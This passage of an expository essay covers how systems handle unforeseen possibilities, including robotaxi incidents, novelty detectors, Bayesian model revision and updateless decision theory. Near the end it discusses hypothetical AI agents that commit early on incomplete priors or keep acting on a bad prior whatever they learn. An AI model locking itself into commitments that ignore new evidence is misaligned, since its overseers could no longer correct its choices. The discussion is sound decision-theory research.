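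The software first used the "other" label when the car was about 100 metres from the object, which was early enough, since braking within Uber's limits would have stopped the car in about 42 metres. But the software's only response to the label was to assume that the object would stay still. A catch-all label is useless without a sound response, and this one was harmful because the software also discarded the evidence that the object was moving each time it switched to or from "other".

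A car that can't identify an object does better to keep tracking it than to brake hard every time, which would make it stop for plastic bags. Something that has been moving towards the car's lane for three seconds will probably keep moving, whatever it is. After the crash, Uber changed its system to keep tracking such objects. It also allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, removed the braking delay and stopped disabling the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

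In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But the software correctly labelled the woman as a pedestrian, so the simulation did not test how it would treat an object it could not identify.

Uber's software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Yet the company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they regularly met such pedestrians, and their training covered these encounters. Unlike the man who never considered a driveway regulation and had nobody to remind him, Uber already had the missing information but had not built it into the car.

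### Robotaxis in a power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had prepared its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, though they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross and wait for the reply. Waymo (2025) says in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its public account of the event, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

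At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and replies slowed. Cars waited at intersections, and Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

In a later filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo adds that the total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion and erratic drivers, so it does not measure how often the cars failed to handle dark signals.

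The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) puts more weight on the consequences. It says people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo had only 829 in the area, so the agency probably counted each stop as a separate car. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

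Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights but had not adequately prepared for so many at once. Asking a person for help works well when requests are rare and unrelated, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars send the same request at the same time. If remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 15 arrive, 100 cars will be waiting after 20 minutes, and the next car will wait 10 minutes for an answer.

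This problem shows up in the number of requests across the fleet. No novelty score computed from a single car's cameras would reveal it, because each dark signal looks much like any other. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests.

Stopping or retreating is a common fallback for a single robot, but it can be a bad one for a fleet on public roads. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, so an event that makes cars ask for help can also prevent them from getting it. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, describes robotaxis blocking one another. To clear such a jam, staff may have to move certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each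 car separately.

Waymo describes the confirmation requests as a precaution from its early deployment and says that the changes will let cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. Waymo does not report in either account how often remote staff told a car not to proceed, so outsiders cannot judge how much safety those checks provided.

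### Floods and closed lanes

An incident described in a 2026 Waymo recall repeated part of the Tempe failure. On April 20, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross. The detector worked, but the car only slowed down when it should have stopped, and the water did turn out to be impassable. The recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), was filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety, and covered 3,791 vehicles.

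Waymo's interim remedy was to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This depends on someone predicting where the water will be, rather than on the car judging the water correctly. On November 18, heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at around 11 a.m. One car still blocked traffic at a flooded intersection and another was disabled, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register of incidents based on press reports.

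Freeway construction zones caused more persistent problems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps without recognizing them. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The notice gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognize the construction zone, which a better detector would fix, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which would need a different fix.

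Waymo updated the software in June to address both causes and to slow down when a car *might* be in a construction zone. Its cars began returning to freeways on June 25. In November, California barred them from the state's freeways after three entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. In a separate incident, a car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt in the construction incident and no car hit anything. It also restricted freeway driving elsewhere while reviewing its performance.

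Two more recalls followed, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police used hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that 4,488 vehicles were affected, the whole driverless fleet. Waymo said the lane recall concerned unusual circumstances, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

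The November events may have had different causes from those in May, but they show that the June update did not cover every kind of closed lane. Roadworks are common, so engineers could have foreseen the general problem, but they find it hard to list all the layouts, signs and human gestures that can mean "do not enter".

These recalls don't show that Waymo's cars are getting worse at handling such situations. The fleet grew by about 18% between the flood recall and the November recalls, and more driving produces more incidents even if the rate stays the same. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links the company's expansion to 15 US cities with a stream of situations that its cars have no script for. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many closures and floods the cars handled correctly, and the recall notices don't include those numbers.

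### Strangers in face identification

Designers of face identification systems expect an unknown class, because many of the people photographed will not be in the system's gallery of known people. The system computes a similarity score between the photograph and each person in the gallery, and returns those who score above a threshold. If nobody does, it should reject the photograph as showing a stranger.

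The US standards agency, NIST, measures both kinds of error in its tests of these systems. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that wrongly return someone. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person. As with other detectors, a stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate.

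The size of the gallery matters as well, because every additional person is another chance for a stranger to match. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is *f*, and the comparisons are independent, a stranger matches at least one of *N* people with probability:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If a stranger has a one in a million chance, *f*, of being falsely matched to any one person in the gallery, the chance of at least one false match is about 1% for a gallery of 10,000 people but 63% for a gallery of a million. Keeping it at 1% for the larger gallery would require a stricter threshold, with an *f* of about one in 100 million. That threshold would also reject more photographs of people who are in the gallery, such as those taken in bad light. The same software could therefore work well in a small office but fail with a national database, even if the strangers were the same.

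A tester can measure these errors by leaving some people out of the gallery and searching for them. Classifier benchmarks do something similar, but an omitted person represents future strangers much better than an omitted animal represents whatever else might appear in a photograph. The omitted person and the stranger both have human faces, and the tester can collect millions of those. In the terms of the dispute over the catch-all, this lets us estimate the probability of the evidence given "none of the above". The estimate becomes unreliable if later strangers differ from the tester's sample, for example because many are close relatives of people in the gallery.

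### Searching for unforeseen physics

Physicists often hope to find something they had not considered. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second, far more often than an experiment can record. The CMS experiment uses a filter called a trigger to immediately select which collisions to keep. Most of the trigger's rules select for listed patterns, such as a particle with very high energy, so they could discard a new kind of event that matches none of them.

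An anomaly trigger is meant to catch some of these events. It uses a neural network trained on ordinary collisions to score each new collision for novelty. Physicists set the score threshold so that the trigger selects a chosen number of events per second, because the experiment can record only a limited number.

Suppose the trigger may keep 100 of the 40 million crossings each second, or one in 400,000. It will keep about 100 whether or not any of them contain new physics, so the number of flags doesn't indicate whether new physics is present. Most could be rare examples of familiar processes. The trigger only preserves the data, and physicists have to look for a discovery afterwards.

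Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, explain why a rare event is weak evidence of new physics. They call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. A rare event that occurs at the predicted rate supports the model. For example, detectors pick up gravitational waves from merging black holes at rates that agree with theory. Evidence against a model comes from events that happen at the wrong rate, have unexpected properties or should not happen at all.

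Even a surprising rate may be due to chance. Particle physicists usually require a result of five standard deviations (5σ) before they claim a discovery. If nothing new is present, the probability of a result at least that strong is about 3 in 10 million. At 3σ it is about 1 in 740, so someone who checks 1,000 independent patterns should expect one or two false discoveries. Stronger results have also disappeared. A claimed particle called the pentaquark reached 4.6σ in 2003, but later experiments failed to reproduce it. An excess of photon pairs at the Large Hadron Collider reached 3.9σ in 2015 and vanished when more data came in.

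A measurement can also depart from a model's predictions without being evidence of new physics, because the error is in the part of the model that describes the instrument or the foreground. In 2011, the OPERA experiment seemed to find neutrinos travelling faster than light. The surprise prompted further checks, which traced the result to faulty timing equipment. In 2014, researchers working on the BICEP2 telescope announced signs of gravitational waves from the early universe, which later turned out to be dust in our own galaxy.

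An unexpected observation sometimes shows that the theory is wrong. In 1998, two teams trying to measure how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing down found that it was speeding up. They and other astronomers checked for dust, calibration errors and bias in the choice of objects before accepting the result. Unlike the software in the Tempe car, the astronomers had a procedure for an observation that fitted none of their expectations, and years to carry it out.

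Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn that no single test can confirm that a model is correct. A model can reproduce all the available measurements and still be wrong about the process that produced them, in which case a detector has no anomaly to flag.

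## What a novelty flag tells a decision maker

A driverless car, unlike the astronomers of 1998, has to respond to a novelty flag at once, before anyone knows what caused it. The flag is evidence for the catch-all, "none of the above", but it does not indicate what is true instead, and it may be a false alarm.

### How far a flag raises the probability

Suppose that 1% of inputs come from unseen classes, and that a detector flags 40% of these and 5% of familiar inputs. The 40% is close to what the Vendi score achieved on near image sets. Out of 10,000 inputs, the detector flags 40 of the 100 from unseen classes and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. A flagged input therefore has about a 7.5% chance (40 in 535) of coming from an unseen class. Among the 9,465 unflagged inputs, 60 come from unseen classes, or 0.63%.

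A flag multiplies the odds of an unseen class by 40/5, or 8. The absence of a flag multiplies them by 60/95, or about 0.63, which is weak evidence against an unseen class because this detector misses most inputs from unseen classes.

If the probabilities before the flag were 66% for a cat, 33% for a dog and 1% for anything else, the flag changes them to about 62%, 31% and 7.5%. A cat is still twice as probable as a dog if the detector raises false alarms equally often for both, so the flag doesn't help a decision maker choose between them. It also doesn't help identify what else the animal might be.

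Something other than a new class may have caused the flag, so Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend designing comparisons that narrow down the explanations. For example, if only one of a company's ten cameras produces extra flags, a dirty lens is a better explanation than a new kind of animal.

### When the flag should change the decision

Let *c* be the loss from deferring to a person and *L* the loss from acting on an input from an unseen class, and assume that acting on a familiar input causes no loss. By the same reasoning as in Chow's reject rule, deferring is better when *L*/*c* is greater than 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the input comes from an unseen class. That threshold is about 13 if the detector flags the input, 158 if it doesn't, and 100 if there is no detector.

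The detector therefore affects the decision only if *L*/*c* lies between about 13 and 158. Below 13, the system should act even on flagged inputs, and above 158 it should defer even on unflagged inputs. If deferring costs £2 in reviewer time, the detector is useful only when a mistake on an unseen class costs between about £27 and £315.

A better detector widens the range:

| Unseen-class inputs caught | False alarms | Probability after a flag | Probability after silence | Range of *L*/*c* where the detector matters |
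|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 7.5% | 0.63% | 13 to 158 |
| 80% | 5% | 13.9% | 0.21% | 7 to 471 |
| 40% | 1% | 28.8% | 0.61% | 3.5 to 164 |
| 80% | 1% | 44.7% | 0.20% | 2.2 to 491 |

Reducing false alarms mainly lowers the bottom of the range, because it makes a flag more credible. Catching more unseen classes mainly raises the top, because it makes the absence of a flag more reassuring. A designer should therefore work on false alarms first if the system's mistakes are minor, and on misses first if they are serious. If a detector flags 5% of inputs from known and unseen classes alike, as random scores would, the range shrinks to a single value, 100.

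Even a weak detector can be useful within its range. If *L* is 50 times *c*, always acting leads to an average loss of 0.5*c* per input. Following the first detector in the table reduces the loss by about 30%, to 0.35*c*, of which 0.05*c* comes from deferrals and 0.30*c* from the unseen classes it misses.

### Finding a base rate

The 1% in this calculation is an assumption, and the right decision depends heavily on it. With the first detector and *L* still at 50 times *c*, the system should follow the flags if 1% of inputs come from unseen classes. If 0.1% do, the range runs from 126 to 1,583, so the system should ignore the flags and act on every input. If 10% do, the range is 2 to 15, so the system should defer on every input.

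Someone unaware of the missing possibilities has no obvious way to choose among these rates. In a 1962 discussion, reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician G. A. Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only if we account for every possibility, and that we can never list every hypothesis that might explain the data. The detector's 40% has a similar weakness because it comes from unseen classes that an experimenter chose.

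Class counts can supply a base rate when new classes keep arriving from a stable source, as in the Good-Turing estimate for insects. Schipper examines a more general rule for a person who has seen *n* items of *k* kinds:

P(next item is a new kind) = (α*k* + θ) / (*n* + θ)

The parameter θ reflects how strongly she expected novelties at the start, and α reflects how much each past novelty raises her expectation of another. The biologist had caught 50 insects of eight species. With α = 0 and θ = 1, a rule that De Morgan published in 1838, her chance of a new species next is 1/51, or 2%. With α = 0.5 it is 5/51, or 10%. A flag from the first detector would raise these figures to 14% and 47%. Schipper derives α and θ from a person's choices between bets, so they are that person's opinions. The counts constrain the probability but don't determine it, and a system that never learns the true labels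 of its inputs has no counts to use.

Such a system can still count its flags. If the 5% and 40% are correct, the share of inputs from unseen classes is:

(share flagged − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05)

A flag rate of 5.35% would mean that 1% of inputs come from unseen classes. But in 10,000 inputs, those classes add only 35 flags, and chance alone typically moves the total by about 22. The designer needs about 100,000 inputs for a clear result. Even then, a new camera that raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 5.35% would produce the same count with no unseen classes.

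### Putting a cost on something nobody has described

The calculation also requires *L*, the average loss from acting on an unseen class. Experience can give a poor estimate of this average. Suppose that 99% of unseen classes each cause a loss of 10*c* and the other 1% each cause a loss of 10,000*c*. The average loss is about 110*c*, well inside the first detector's range. But a designer who has met 50 unseen classes has a 61% chance of having met none of the high-loss ones, and would then estimate *L* at 10*c* and ignore the flags.

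Karni and Vierø fill this gap by assuming a single utility for everything unknown, but the unknown need not be a loss. Vierø gives the example of the drug sildenafil, whose unforeseen side effect led to its main use today, as Viagra. A rule that counts every unknown as a loss would fail to account for such discoveries.

An assumed value makes the calculation possible but adds no evidence. With the break-even range, the designer has to judge only whether *L*/*c* lies between 13 and 158. The ratio is probably lower for sorting holiday photographs and may be much higher for choosing a drug dose. In many uses it will be so far outside the range that a rough guess is enough.

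### When to give up a model

So far the decision maker has kept her model and moved some probability to the catch-all. Repeated surprises may be a reason to replace the model. The statistician George Box treated this as a separate task. His paper *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) divides a model into a part for criticism and a part for estimation. Box (1982) argues that Bayes' theorem completely solves estimation but cannot handle the most essential part of criticism, because its results are always conditional on the model.

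Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, describe an overall check. The model implies a probability for every possible set of data, *y*. The investigator calculates how often the model, M, would produce data less probable than those observed:

Pr( *p*(*y* | M) < *p*(*y*_observed | M) | M )

If the result is unusually small, the model's estimates are of doubtful relevance. Bailey and Box add that this check doesn't show how the model fails, so they recommend separate checks for particular faults.

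A novelty score, like any other check on a model, can detect only the kind of departure it measures. For example, a coin might alternate between heads and tails for 20 flips when the model assumes a fair coin with independent flips. Every sequence of 20 flips has the same probability under that model, so a check based on the probability of the whole sequence gives the same result for all of them. Counting heads also finds nothing wrong, since there are ten. Counting the switches between heads and tails does reveal the problem, because a fair coin switches every time in only one of 524,288 runs.

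Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe a model of American voting that assumed income affected votes equally in every state. Graphs of the survey data against the model's predictions showed a poor fit before there was a better model. A revised model then showed a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in Mississippi than in Connecticut. Physicists likewise knew around 1900 that Newtonian physics had serious problems, although they had no replacement.

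### Ortoleva's threshold

Box's approach doesn't specify what to believe after rejecting a model. *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) gives a complete rule. A person has several candidate models and a probability for each, but she uses only the most probable one. If that model gave the observed event a probability above a chosen threshold, she updates by Bayes' rule. Otherwise she updates the probabilities of all the candidate models and uses whichever is now most probable.

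In an earlier working paper, Ortoleva (2010) uses the example of an investor surprised by a financial crisis. Suppose she gives 90% probability to a "calm" model, in which a crash has a 1% chance each year, and 10% to a "fragile" model, in which the chance is 30%. She starts with the calm model and reconsiders it if something happens that had less than a 5% chance under it. After a crash, the fragile model's probability rises to (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01), or 77%. She adopts it entirely and expects another crash with probability 30%, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would average the two models and arrive at 23%. If she had originally given the calm model 99%, it would still be the more probable model after the crash, and she would keep it despite the failed test.

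Under Ortoleva's rule, a decision maker always picks her new model from the set she started with, so she can only return to a possibility she had set aside. The rule offers no guidance to an investor whose models all omit the cause of a crisis.

In *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, Weinstein (2010) raises two further objections. First, the theory can fit almost any way of revising beliefs, because the threshold may be close to one and the probabilities of the models are free to vary. Second, every possible outcome may be improbable. Any particular sequence of 20 fair coin flips has a probability below one in a million, so a person with a 5% threshold who learned the full sequence would always reconsider her model.

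Weinstein limits the overall chance that a person abandons her model if it is correct. Abandoning a model departs from Bayes' rule, which exposes her to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that she accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. He proves that this loss is at most the probability she initially gave to abandoning her model multiplied by the most she would stake. If that probability is 1% and she stakes up to £1,000, the guaranteed loss cannot exceed £10, so occasional changes of model cost her little.

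A single novelty flag is not enough reason to abandon a model, because false alarms are too frequent. If each familiar input has an independent 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, 100 familiar inputs will produce at least one flag 99.4% of the time. Waiting for 12 flags in 100 inputs reduces the chance of wrongly abandoning the model to about 0.4%. But if the detector flags only 40% of inputs from unseen classes, about a fifth of all inputs must come from those classes to produce an average of 12 flags, so this rule would detect only a large change.

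A surprising signal can also be a reason to doubt the signal itself. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), the less likely a signal was, the more weight a person gives to the possibility that it carries no information. She therefore changes her beliefs less than Ortoleva's investor does. Distrust is the better response to a single flag from the first detector, since more than 92% of its flags are false alarms. The case for doubting the model grows stronger as flags accumulate and checks rule out a faulty camera.

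Neither reaction is necessarily irrational. *Alternatives to Bayesian Updating* (Ortoleva, 2024) separately discusses people who question their original probabilities and people who are merely biased. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that some departures from Bayes' rule can outperform it when the model is wrong.

### An agent that values surprise

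In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study people whose actions determine which surprises they encounter. Each person considers several causal models. If she observes something that every model rules out, she switches to a reserve set of beliefs, which she may not have expected to use.

In one example, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but people start breeding cobras, some escape, and his payoff is −5. His model cannot explain the result, so he revises the model and withdraws the bounty. In another, a tribe performs a ritual before every sunrise because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises each day as they predict. Their model is wrong, but they don't find out because they never skip the ritual.

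A third example shows that a model can be wrong without any single observation being shocking. An agent chooses between two actions. Under one of her models, the first action has a 75% chance of success and the second 50%. Under the other, the figures are reversed. Both actions actually succeed half the time. Whichever action she repeats, the evidence gradually favours the model under which the other action is better, so she switches back and forth forever. Everything she observes is possible under both models, so a rule that waits for an impossible observation would never apply. A predictive check on the success rates of both actions would eventually reject both models.

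Halpern and colleagues then let the agent suspect that her models are incomplete. For each action *a*, she has a probability ξ(*a*) of a surprise that none of her models can explain. She also assigns a value *v*\* to learning something unforeseeable. The value of the action is:

ξ(*a*) × *v*\* + (1 − ξ(*a*)) × (value of *a* if nothing inexplicable happens)

Suppose the tribe values performing the ritual at 10 and skipping it at 2, counting later effects, and sees a 20% chance of a surprise if it skips and none if it performs. If it values the surprise at *v*\*, skipping is worth 0.2*v*\* + 1.6, which is more than 10 when *v*\* is above 42. A surprise is most appealing when the familiar options are poor, so a tribe that is content with its mornings may never skip the ritual to find out what happens.

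The formula gives an agent a reason to look for gaps in her understanding, which Box's checks and Ortoleva's threshold do not. But *v*\* is only her best guess about an experience she cannot describe, and it must account for both what she would learn and what she might lose. For example, a car company may learn a great deal the first time one of its cars enters floodwater, but it may also lose the car. Halpern and colleagues let the probability of surprise change with each observation, so a novelty flag could be a reason to raise it, though they do not specify by how much.

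### Whether a flag amounts to awareness

A sceptic might object that a novelty flag has nothing to do with unawareness. The designer foresaw "unfamiliar" as an outcome, chose the threshold and decided what should follow. The system's model therefore has four cases, because an input is either familiar or unfamiliar and the detector either flags it or doesn't. The calculation that took 1% to 7.5% was an ordinary use of Bayes' theorem on those cases. On this view, a flag is an event the model already includes.

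This correctly describes the program. Gelman and Shalizi distinguish between a "Bayesian agent", which can only redistribute probability among the hypotheses it began with, and the scientist using it, who can look at a failed check and write a new model. Adding "none of the above" to the agent's list does not remove this limit. They also warn that adding it would generally change the agent's other conclusions substantially, even if someone could calculate how well that option explains the data.

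But awareness of unawareness does not require a person to step outside her own list either. Karni and Vierø's decision maker has "none of the above" on her list from the start, and lacks only a description of what it contains. A designer who provides for unfamiliar inputs is in the same position. She can expect some fish to be missing from a list of 1,000 classes without having thought of the Denison barb.

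Whether a catch-all category works as awareness of unawareness depends on what the rest of the system does with the flag. Uber's software had an "other" label but treated every object with that label as stationary, so the label worked like another known class with a false description. KnowNo, the method for household robots, responds to "an option not listed here" by asking a person, who may be able to supply the missing option. A biologist who receives a flagged insect can name the new species and add it to the list. In both of these cases, someone can later describe part of what the catch-all covers and leave the rest open.

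Recognizing a new possibility depends as much on the designer and the people who respond to the flag as on the detector, and the flag covers only the kind of gap the designer had in mind. A flag for unseen objects accounts for a new animal or an unusual vehicle, but not for an unknown action, a mistaken goal or a harm nobody considered.

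## Reopening a commitment after an unforeseen possibility

Nobody arranged the financial crash that made Ortoleva's investor change her model, but an opponent in a negotiation who knows that surprises change her plans has a reason to produce them. Decision theorists have studied an "updateless" agent that is harder to influence in this way. It chooses a policy, which specifies an action for every possible observation. It picks the policy that looks best given its prior, the probabilities it started with. The policy can respond to evidence, for example by prescribing an umbrella if it rains, but the agent doesn't choose again after each observation, even if a different action now looks better.

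The difficulty is that the prior may have left out a possibility that would have changed the choice.

### A game of Chicken

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, illustrate the problem with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or "dare" by driving straight on. One driver, the predictor, moves first but can perfectly predict how the other, Alice, will respond. Alice sees his move before making hers. Her payoffs include:

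| What happens | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|
| Alice dares and the predictor swerves | 0 |
| Alice swerves and the predictor dares | −1 |
| Both dare | −10 |

If Alice waits to see what the predictor does, she will swerve when he dares, because −1 is better than −10. He foresees this and dares. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he foresees that too and swerves, so she gets 0. An updateless Alice therefore always dares.

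Suppose that some predictors are "crazy", meaning that they dare regardless of Alice's policy. They need not be irrational. In more realistic bargaining, such an opponent might have committed to a principle of fairness that Alice has never considered. If a predictor is crazy with probability *p*, always daring has an expected payoff of −10*p*. Swerving in response to a dare gives −1 against either type, so swerving is better when *p* is above 1/10.

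Macé and colleagues focus on a case in which Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She commits to always daring, and the predictor dares too. Under her model, this had no chance of happening. They assume that the surprise makes her think of the crazy type, and ask whether she should still carry out her plan.

### Keeping the plan or judging it again

A "closed-minded" agent ignores the discovery and dares. Macé and colleagues consider this clearly undesirable when the prior left out something important. Closed-mindedness can also leave the agent without instructions, for instance if she discovers halfway through a game that the rules forbid her planned move.

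An "open-minded" agent forms a new prior, the one she now thinks she should have had at the start. She then follows the best policy under that prior among those consistent with her past actions. If Alice gives the two types equal probability, which Macé and colleagues offer only as a simple example, always daring is worth −5, so she swerves. They don't settle how she should choose the new prior, and they doubt that reverse Bayesianism can serve as a general rule.

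Forming a new prior is different from updating on the dare. Suppose Alice decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 5%. Always daring is then worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she still dares. A normal predictor would have foreseen her policy and swerved, so this one must be crazy, and she will crash. An ordinary Bayesian would infer this and swerve, but normal predictors would then dare her every time. The open-minded agent corrects her list of possibilities and still deters normal predictors from daring her.

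That advantage is incomplete. If the new prior puts *p* above 1/10, a normal predictor can foresee that Alice will swerve once she thinks of the crazy type. He therefore dares in order to make her think of it, and she gets −1 where she would have had 0. Macé and colleagues define a third kind of agent, which revises its policy unless doing so would make it exploitable. In this game, it behaves like the closed-minded agent:

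| Alice's rule | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Open-minded | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Open-minded unless exploitable | 0 | −10 | −5 |

Macé and colleagues prefer the second rule. They argue that if Alice endorses her new prior, she has to accept some exploitation as a consequence of the best policy. If she had known about crazy predictors from the start, she would have planned to swerve when dared, and normal predictors would have exploited that too.

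This answers the charge that open-mindedness is irrational, but it doesn't remove the incentive to exploit it. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences want to commit as early as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. Macé and colleagues worry that early advanced AI systems might commit while their priors still lack important hypotheses. An open-minded agent can correct its own hasty commitments, but an opponent can still gain by committing to dare and letting the open-minded agent learn of it, so agents still have a reason to commit first.

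### New possibilities and further thought

Becoming aware of a possibility differs from thinking harder about one already considered. Someone who first realizes that the world might be a computer simulation becomes aware of a new possibility. If she later works out an argument that this is likely, she has only found an implication of what she already believed. Many discoveries involve both. Few people would have thought of the exact law *F* = *ma* before learning physics, but some had imagined an object drifting through empty space forever and thought it improbable.

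In the game of Chicken, Alice's awareness grows if she considers for the first time a driver who always dares. If she had already given such drivers a probability of 2%, and then worked out from facts she already knew that 15% was more reasonable, the change would matter just as much for her decision, but it would not add a new possibility to those she had considered. Macé and colleagues set aside the question of how an updateless agent should handle conclusions it reaches by reasoning alone.

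A new possibility may also make no difference. If Alice had based her prior on how often drivers in general fail to swerve, it would already include the crazy ones. Learning why they don't swerve would help her explain the rate but give her no reason to change her policy.

### Demski's case for changing the prior

Demski (2024) argues for revision on other grounds in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory). The essay begins with a thought experiment in which Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays even when it knows the coin landed tails. In Demski's version, Omega returns every week with the same request about the same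 toss. The calculation never changes, so the agent keeps paying forever to benefit a world it knows didn't happen.

A second example may be more troubling to readers who are happy to keep paying. Suppose the prior gives a 50% chance to a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. An updateless agent on Earth will refuse Omega's request in order to please the lizards, however much evidence it has that it is on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn which world it lives in, but Demski points out that such a prior will contain many strange worlds like this one.

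Demski concludes that an agent should revise its prior as it learns which prior is correct. If designers gave an AI two candidate versions of human beliefs, one of which would lead to catastrophe, they would want it to find out which was right and act on the answer. People, too, are still working out which prior they endorse.

One commenter on the essay objected that an ordinary Bayesian can also have a bad prior, such as a strong belief in a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski replied that an ordinary learner has ways to correct such beliefs, whereas evidence never reduces the weight that an updateless agent gives to the lizards. Another commenter suggested that worlds that reward an action might cancel out those that punish it. Demski doubted that everything would cancel but agreed that the original claim was too strong.

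A third commenter argued that an updateless agent can already learn. In the commenter's example, one envelope contains $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. The best policy is to do the calculation and open the envelope with the $100, which the agent can do without changing its prior. Demski accepts this for hypotheses that assign value only to what happens in their own world, but not for "nosy neighbours", which also assign value to what happens in other worlds.

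Suppose an AI thinks it equally likely that puppies or rainbows are what matters, and it can produce puppies worth 90 or rainbows worth 100. If each hypothesis applies only to the world where it is true, finding out which one matters and acting on the answer is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50. If each hypothesis applies equally to both worlds, finding out is still worth 95, but always making rainbows is worth 100, so the AI will make rainbows whatever it learns. How much this matters depends on how much weight a sensible prior would give to hypotheses that apply to both worlds, which nobody has settled.

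The most basic objection was that an agent cannot tell in general which updates are safe. Updating can lose it the strategic benefits of commitment, but without updating it may be stuck with a bad prior forever. Demski proposed a compromise in which the agent pays Omega only some of the time. In a toy example, the agent has $500, Omega visits five times, and the agent maximizes the product of its final wealth after heads and after tails. Paying twice is best, because $20,500 × $300 is slightly more than the $30,500 × $200 from paying three times. The commenter answered that the agent still has to either pay or refuse on each visit.

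An agent that updates may also have a reason to rebuild itself as one that doesn't. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that updateless agents would preserve their way of deciding either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results on when agents keep their properties over time, covering several versions of updateless decision theory.

Demski's examples support a different kind of revision from Alice's. Her prior lacked a possibility, while the prior with the lizards gives too much weight to one it already contains. Macé and colleagues also want agents to be able to revise a prior that rests on bad principles, but they leave the details for later work. A novelty detector could help only with Alice's problem, since the other prior already includes the lizards.

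### What a flag can contribute

Neither Macé and colleagues nor Demski applies these ideas to novelty detectors. Doing so requires separating two steps that the Chicken example combines. The predictor's dare conflicts with Alice's model, and it also makes her think of the crazy type. The second step is an assumption, similar to the one Zhu and colleagues make about agents that reach an unknown state.

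A detector performs only the first step. When it flags an input, Alice knows that something doesn't fit, but she has no new hypothesis and so no value of *p* to use in −10*p*. She can't yet form the prior that an open-minded agent would use to reconsider the commitment.

The flag doesn't even indicate which way to revise, because it fits explanations that call for opposite actions. Macé and colleagues mention that Alice might respond to the dare by supposing that the predictor really swerved and her senses deceived her. In that case she should dare, but if the predictor is crazy, she should swerve.

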